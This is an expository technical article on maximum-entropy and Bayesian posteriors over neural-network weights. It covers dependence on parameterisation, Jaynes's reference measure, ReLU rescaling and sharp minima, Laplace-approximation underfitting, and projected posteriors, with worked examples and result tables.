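Suppose a programmer stores v = 2w instead of w, and the network halves v before using it. Changing coordinates from w to v changes the entropy by the average of log |dv/dw|. Here dv/dw is 2, so every distribution gains the same log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats per weight, and the distribution that minimises E[L] − T·H doesn't change. The same is true for any linear change of coordinates.

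If a weight w is always positive, the programmer can store v = log w instead. Since dv/dw = 1/w, the entropy changes by −E[log w]. This change depends on the distribution of w, so it can differ between two uniform distributions that fit the data equally well.

| w is uniform between | Entropy of w (nats) | Entropy of log w (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.22 | 0.61 |

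Maximising entropy gives the first distribution if the weight is stored as w and the second if it is stored as log w, even though the network and the data are the same.

Unbounded weights cause another problem. According to de Mathelin and colleagues, the entropy term alone pushes q towards a uniform distribution over the whole weight space. If that space is unbounded, no such distribution exists, because a constant density cannot integrate to one. The user has to set bounds, and a distribution that is uniform in w within those bounds is not uniform in log w.

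### Jaynes's reference measure

Jaynes dealt with this in his 1968 paper on prior probabilities. Imagine replacing the continuous line with a large number of separate points, packed with density m(w). The ordinary discrete entropy then makes sense. As the number of points grows, the entropy minus the logarithm of that number approaches

H_m(q) = −∫ q(w) log [q(w)/m(w)] dw

A change of coordinates multiplies q and m by the same factor, so their ratio and H_m stay the same. With an m that is flat in w, the distribution between 1 and 2 in the table above has the higher entropy however the programmer stores the weight. If m integrates to one, H_m is minus the KL divergence of q from m, so the reference measure acts as a prior. The plain entropy penalty corresponds to a flat m.

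With no data, the distribution that maximises H_m is m itself, so the principle can't determine m. Jaynes looked for m in the symmetries of the problem. If two people are equally ignorant of a scale but use different units, they should assign it the same distribution. That makes m proportional to 1/w, which is flat in log w. This m doesn't integrate to one either, and it isn't obvious which symmetries express ignorance about the millions of weights in a network.

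David MacKay, a physicist who did early work on Bayesian neural networks, pointed out in 1998 that the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the peak of the posterior, depends on the coordinates chosen for the parameters. His 2003 textbook also explains that maximising entropy subject to averages measured from data is equivalent to fitting an exponential-family model by maximum likelihood, which offers no protection against a small sample.

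Andrew Gelman, Daniel Simpson and Michael Betancourt objected to default priors in general, including maximum-entropy ones, in their 2017 paper *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*. They argued that a prior makes sense only as part of a whole model, together with the measurements it is meant to explain. In a neural network, for example, we can't interpret a standard deviation of 1 for a weight until we know what the weight multiplies. Wenzel and colleagues learned how implausible their Gaussian prior was only by drawing networks from it.

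### Rescaling a ReLU network

Changing coordinates relabels the same weights, but different weights in the same coordinates can also compute the same function. In the smallest ReLU network, f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x), multiplying w₁ by a positive number c and dividing w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged for every x. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)² when w₁ > 0, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the example perfectly.

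| Weights | Noise on w₁ and w₂ (standard deviations) | Largest curvature of the loss | Average loss | Entropy of the noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 4 | 0.02 | −1.77 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 200 | 1.00 | −1.77 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 and 0.01 | 200 | 0.02 | −1.77 |

The same noise increases the loss 50 times as much around the second network as around the first. Rescaling the noise along with the weights, as in the last row, restores the original loss.

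The entropies in the table are equal only because each layer has one weight. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second n₂, multiplying the first layer's weights by c and dividing the second's by c adds (n₁ − n₂)·log c nats to the entropy. For a network with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and 10 outputs, ignoring biases, doubling the first layer and halving the second adds about 322,000 nats without changing any prediction. An optimiser free to move the centres could repeat this indefinitely, so E[L] − T·H would have no minimum.

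MaxWEnt avoids the runaway by fixing the centres at the trained weights. With its logarithmic penalty, rescaling the trained network also rescales the best widths, so the sampled networks make the same predictions. The square-root substitute that de Mathelin and colleagues used in their experiments doesn't have this property, because multiplying a width by c changes the penalty by an amount that depends on the width.

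### Sharp minima that generalise

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against the claim that flat minima generalise better. They considered three measures of flatness.

- **The volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss.** This is infinite around every minimum of a ReLU network with no layer of zeros. In the small network, a square of side 0.2 around (1, 1) has area 0.04. Rescaling by 10 turns it into a rectangle around (10, 0.1), with the same losses and the same area, that doesn't overlap the square. Rescaling by 100, 1,000 and so on adds 0.04 each time. Every minimum is then equally flat, which is why studies of volume, such as Yang and colleagues', have to keep the weights within limits.
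- **The curvature of the loss.** A suitable rescaling makes the largest curvature as big as one likes. In deep networks, it can make many directions sharp at once.
- **The highest loss within a small distance ε of the minimum.** Shrink the first layer until its length is below ε. Setting that layer to zero is now a move of less than ε, and it leaves a network that ignores its input.

Rescaling does not change a network's predictions, so for any network that generalises well there is a sharp one that generalises equally well. Dinh and colleagues made the same argument for general changes of coordinates, including commonly used ones such as weight normalisation, which stores a weight vector as a length and a direction. They did not find a similar problem with one variant of the third measure, which searches for the highest loss only within a random subspace.

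*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) argues that such counterexamples are pathological constructions. In practice, optimisers that avoid sharp minima improve test accuracy, and measures of sharpness were the best predictors of generalisation among more than 40 that Jiang and colleagues compared in 2019. Ordinary training starts from weights of a standard size, and weight decay penalises lopsided rescalings. For example, the sum of squared weights is 2 at (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1). Sharpness can therefore be informative about the networks people actually train, even though it can't by itself explain why they generalise.

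A more fundamental reply is that flatness depends on the coordinates, whereas the KL divergence, on which the Bayesian argument for flat minima rests, doesn't. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) attributes the contradiction to this difference, as Dinh and colleagues do. But the KL divergence stays the same only if the prior changes along with the weights. In the table above, the noise around (1, 1) has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from a prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. The rescaled noise around (10, 0.1) has a divergence of 54.1 nats from that prior, and 4.6 nats if the prior is rescaled too. So a reference measure removes the dependence on coordinates, but a fixed one can still give very different divergences for two versions of the same function.

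One way round this is to choose a reference that is unaffected by rescaling, such as Jaynes's m proportional to 1/|w| for each weight. The gain of (n₁ − n₂)·log c then cancels exactly. But this m has infinite mass near zero and for large weights, so it needs limits again. Another way is to put the distribution on functions, giving each function the total probability of all the weight vectors that compute it. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, consider this impractical and know of no work that does it. They look instead at which changes to the weights alter the predictions on the training data.

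### Why the Laplace approximation underfits

The matrix J contains the derivatives of every training output with respect to every weight, with one row per output. A small change d in the weights changes the training outputs by Jd. The directions with Jd = 0 form the kernel of J. Moving the weights a short way within the kernel doesn't affect the training predictions, while moving them at right angles to it does.

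For squared error, the Laplace approximation assigns a variance of 1/(λ + α) to a direction in which JᵀJ has eigenvalue λ, where 1/α is the prior variance. With α = 1, a direction with λ = 10,000 has a variance of 0.0001, while a direction in the kernel, where λ = 0, keeps the prior variance of 1.

In a linear model, this spread has no effect on the training predictions. In a network, the kernel is only a straight-line approximation to the curved set of weights that leave those predictions unchanged. At (1, 1) in the small ReLU network, the kernel direction is (1, −1). A move of length r in that direction changes the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1 − r²/2, as long as w₁ stays positive. If r is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, the average output is about 0.56 instead of the correct 1. To keep the output at 1, the weights would have to follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

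Roy and colleagues use this to explain why the Laplace approximation fits much better when predictions come from the linearised network, the straight-line approximation of the network around its trained weights. The improvement had seemed odd because linearising adds a second approximation. In the linearised network, the output in the example stays at exactly 1 for any r, because kernel moves no longer affect the training predictions.

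They also propose sampling by a random walk that recalculates the kernel as it goes and moves only in directions that change the training predictions. The linearised Laplace approximation corresponds to a single step of this walk. The table gives test accuracy.

| Data set | Laplace, original network | Laplace, linearised network | Random walk, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
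| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The results in the first column are close to chance on the first two data sets. On CIFAR-10, Roy and colleagues had to use a narrow prior to get meaningful samples from the ordinary Laplace approximation, which explains its milder failure there. They also found that the underfitting shrank when they added training data without changing the network's size, which makes the kernel smaller. These results are good evidence for their diagnosis, at least for networks with up to 270,000 weights.

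### Putting all the variance in the kernel

The random walk avoids the kernel, but three members of the same group, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), do the opposite in *Bayes without Underfitting*. They centre a Gaussian on the trained weights, with variance 1/α in every kernel direction and none in directions orthogonal to the kernel, and call it the projected posterior. In the linearised network, every draw makes the same predictions on the training data as the trained weights, so the distribution can't underfit.

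If two features are always equal in training, for example, the data determine only the sum of their weights. With α = 1, the predictive variance is 0 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 2 at the unfamiliar input (1, −1).

The main difficulty is to find the kernel. For 50,000 images with ten outputs each, J has 500,000 rows, and the direct formula requires inverting a matrix of 500,000 by 500,000, which takes about a terabyte to store. Miani and colleagues use a method that the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1949:

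1. Draw a random vector with one number for every weight.
2. Take a small batch of training images and remove the part of the vector that would change their outputs. With 20 images, this requires inverting a matrix of only 200 by 200.
3. Do the same for the next batch, and so on through the training set. Each removal can partly undo the earlier ones.
4. Repeat the whole pass until the vector settles in the directions that every batch allows.
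5. Add the result to the trained weights.

Ten passes take about as much computation as ten passes of ordinary training, and each new sample needs its own run. The memory for the small matrices grows with the square of the number of outputs, which rules out tasks such as generating images. For these tasks, Miani and colleagues fix only the loss on each example rather than every output. J then has one row per example and its kernel is larger, but the loss stays fixed only for small moves.

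The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The score is the highest class probability for the trained network and the variance of the outputs for the other methods. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

| Trained on, tested against | Trained network | Laplace, independent weights | Projected | Loss-projected |
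|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, KMNIST | 84.6 | 74.5 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 71.4 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST | 66.4 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 87.4 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

The projected posterior beat an independent Gaussian in every row, by 12 to 18 points in the first three and by 3 to 5 in the others. It beat the plain network by a wide margin only when the training data were Fashion-MNIST. In a test on photographs of faces, three kinds of face were held out of training, and the projected posterior clearly beat a deep ensemble on two of them. For bald people, its AUROC was 81, against 71 for the ensemble. A linearised Laplace approximation with the same memory limit reached 80, so the projection itself added little there.

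The projected posterior did not change calibration, as expected from its construction for images like the training images. Miani and colleagues report that the loss-projected version improves calibration, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest that it does not.

| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Average confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 89.4% | 95.2% | 0.42 |
| Projected | 89.4% | 95.2% | 0.42 |
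| Loss-projected | 85.5% | 70.1% | 2.64 |

The loss-projected classifier was underconfident by 15 percentage points, whereas the trained network was overconfident by 6. Its NLL was worse than the 2.30 of a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1. The reported ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.56, but a network with 89% accuracy and 95% average confidence can't have an ECE of 0.70 on the usual definition. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, the changes were small: the ECE fell from 0.136 to 0.107, the accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%, and the NLL rose from 1.36 to 1.43.

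The method also assumes that the training labels contain almost no noise. If they are noisy, the model should be somewhat uncertain about its predictions on the training inputs, and Miani and colleagues leave that case open. The kernel may also be small. MNIST has 600,000 training outputs, so a network with 44,000 weights, the size Roy and colleagues used, has a nonzero kernel only if many rows of J are redundant.

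### What is left of maximum entropy over weights?

With an explicit reference measure m, the objective becomes E[L] + T·KL(q‖m), which no longer depends on how the weights are parameterised. At T = 1/n, it is the variational free energy with m as the prior. Jaynes's principle still gives a reason to prefer this objective to others, but it doesn't determine m.

The choice of reference hardly matters for a weight that the data determine. If the data fix w at 5 ± 0.01, a reference that is flat in log w varies by only 0.4% over that range, so it gives practically the same answer as one that is flat in w. But the choice matters for the toy network's w₂, whose input was always zero in training. Suppose we know only that w₂ lies between 0.01 and 100. A reference that is flat in w₂ gives a 1% probability that it is below 1, and one that is flat in log w₂ gives 50%. More training data with x₂ = 0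 would not change either figure, so the reference determines how uncertain the prediction at x₂ = 1 is.

De Mathelin and colleagues criticise zero-centred Gaussian priors for adding unintended information. The same criticism applies to a flat distribution over raw weights, because it favours large values of log w. MaxWEnt's success at flagging unfamiliar inputs is evidence that its reference suits that task, but it doesn't show that the reference is neutral.

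The projected posterior also makes it hard to treat the weight entropy H(q) as a measure of useful diversity. It has zero variance in every direction that the data determine, so its H(q) is minus infinity, the same as for a single network. Yet its draws disagree about unfamiliar inputs, often by enough to identify those inputs as unfamiliar. Conversely, spreading the weights along some kernel directions adds no disagreement. In the small ReLU network, spreading them along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 raises their entropy, but every network on that curve gives the same output for every input.
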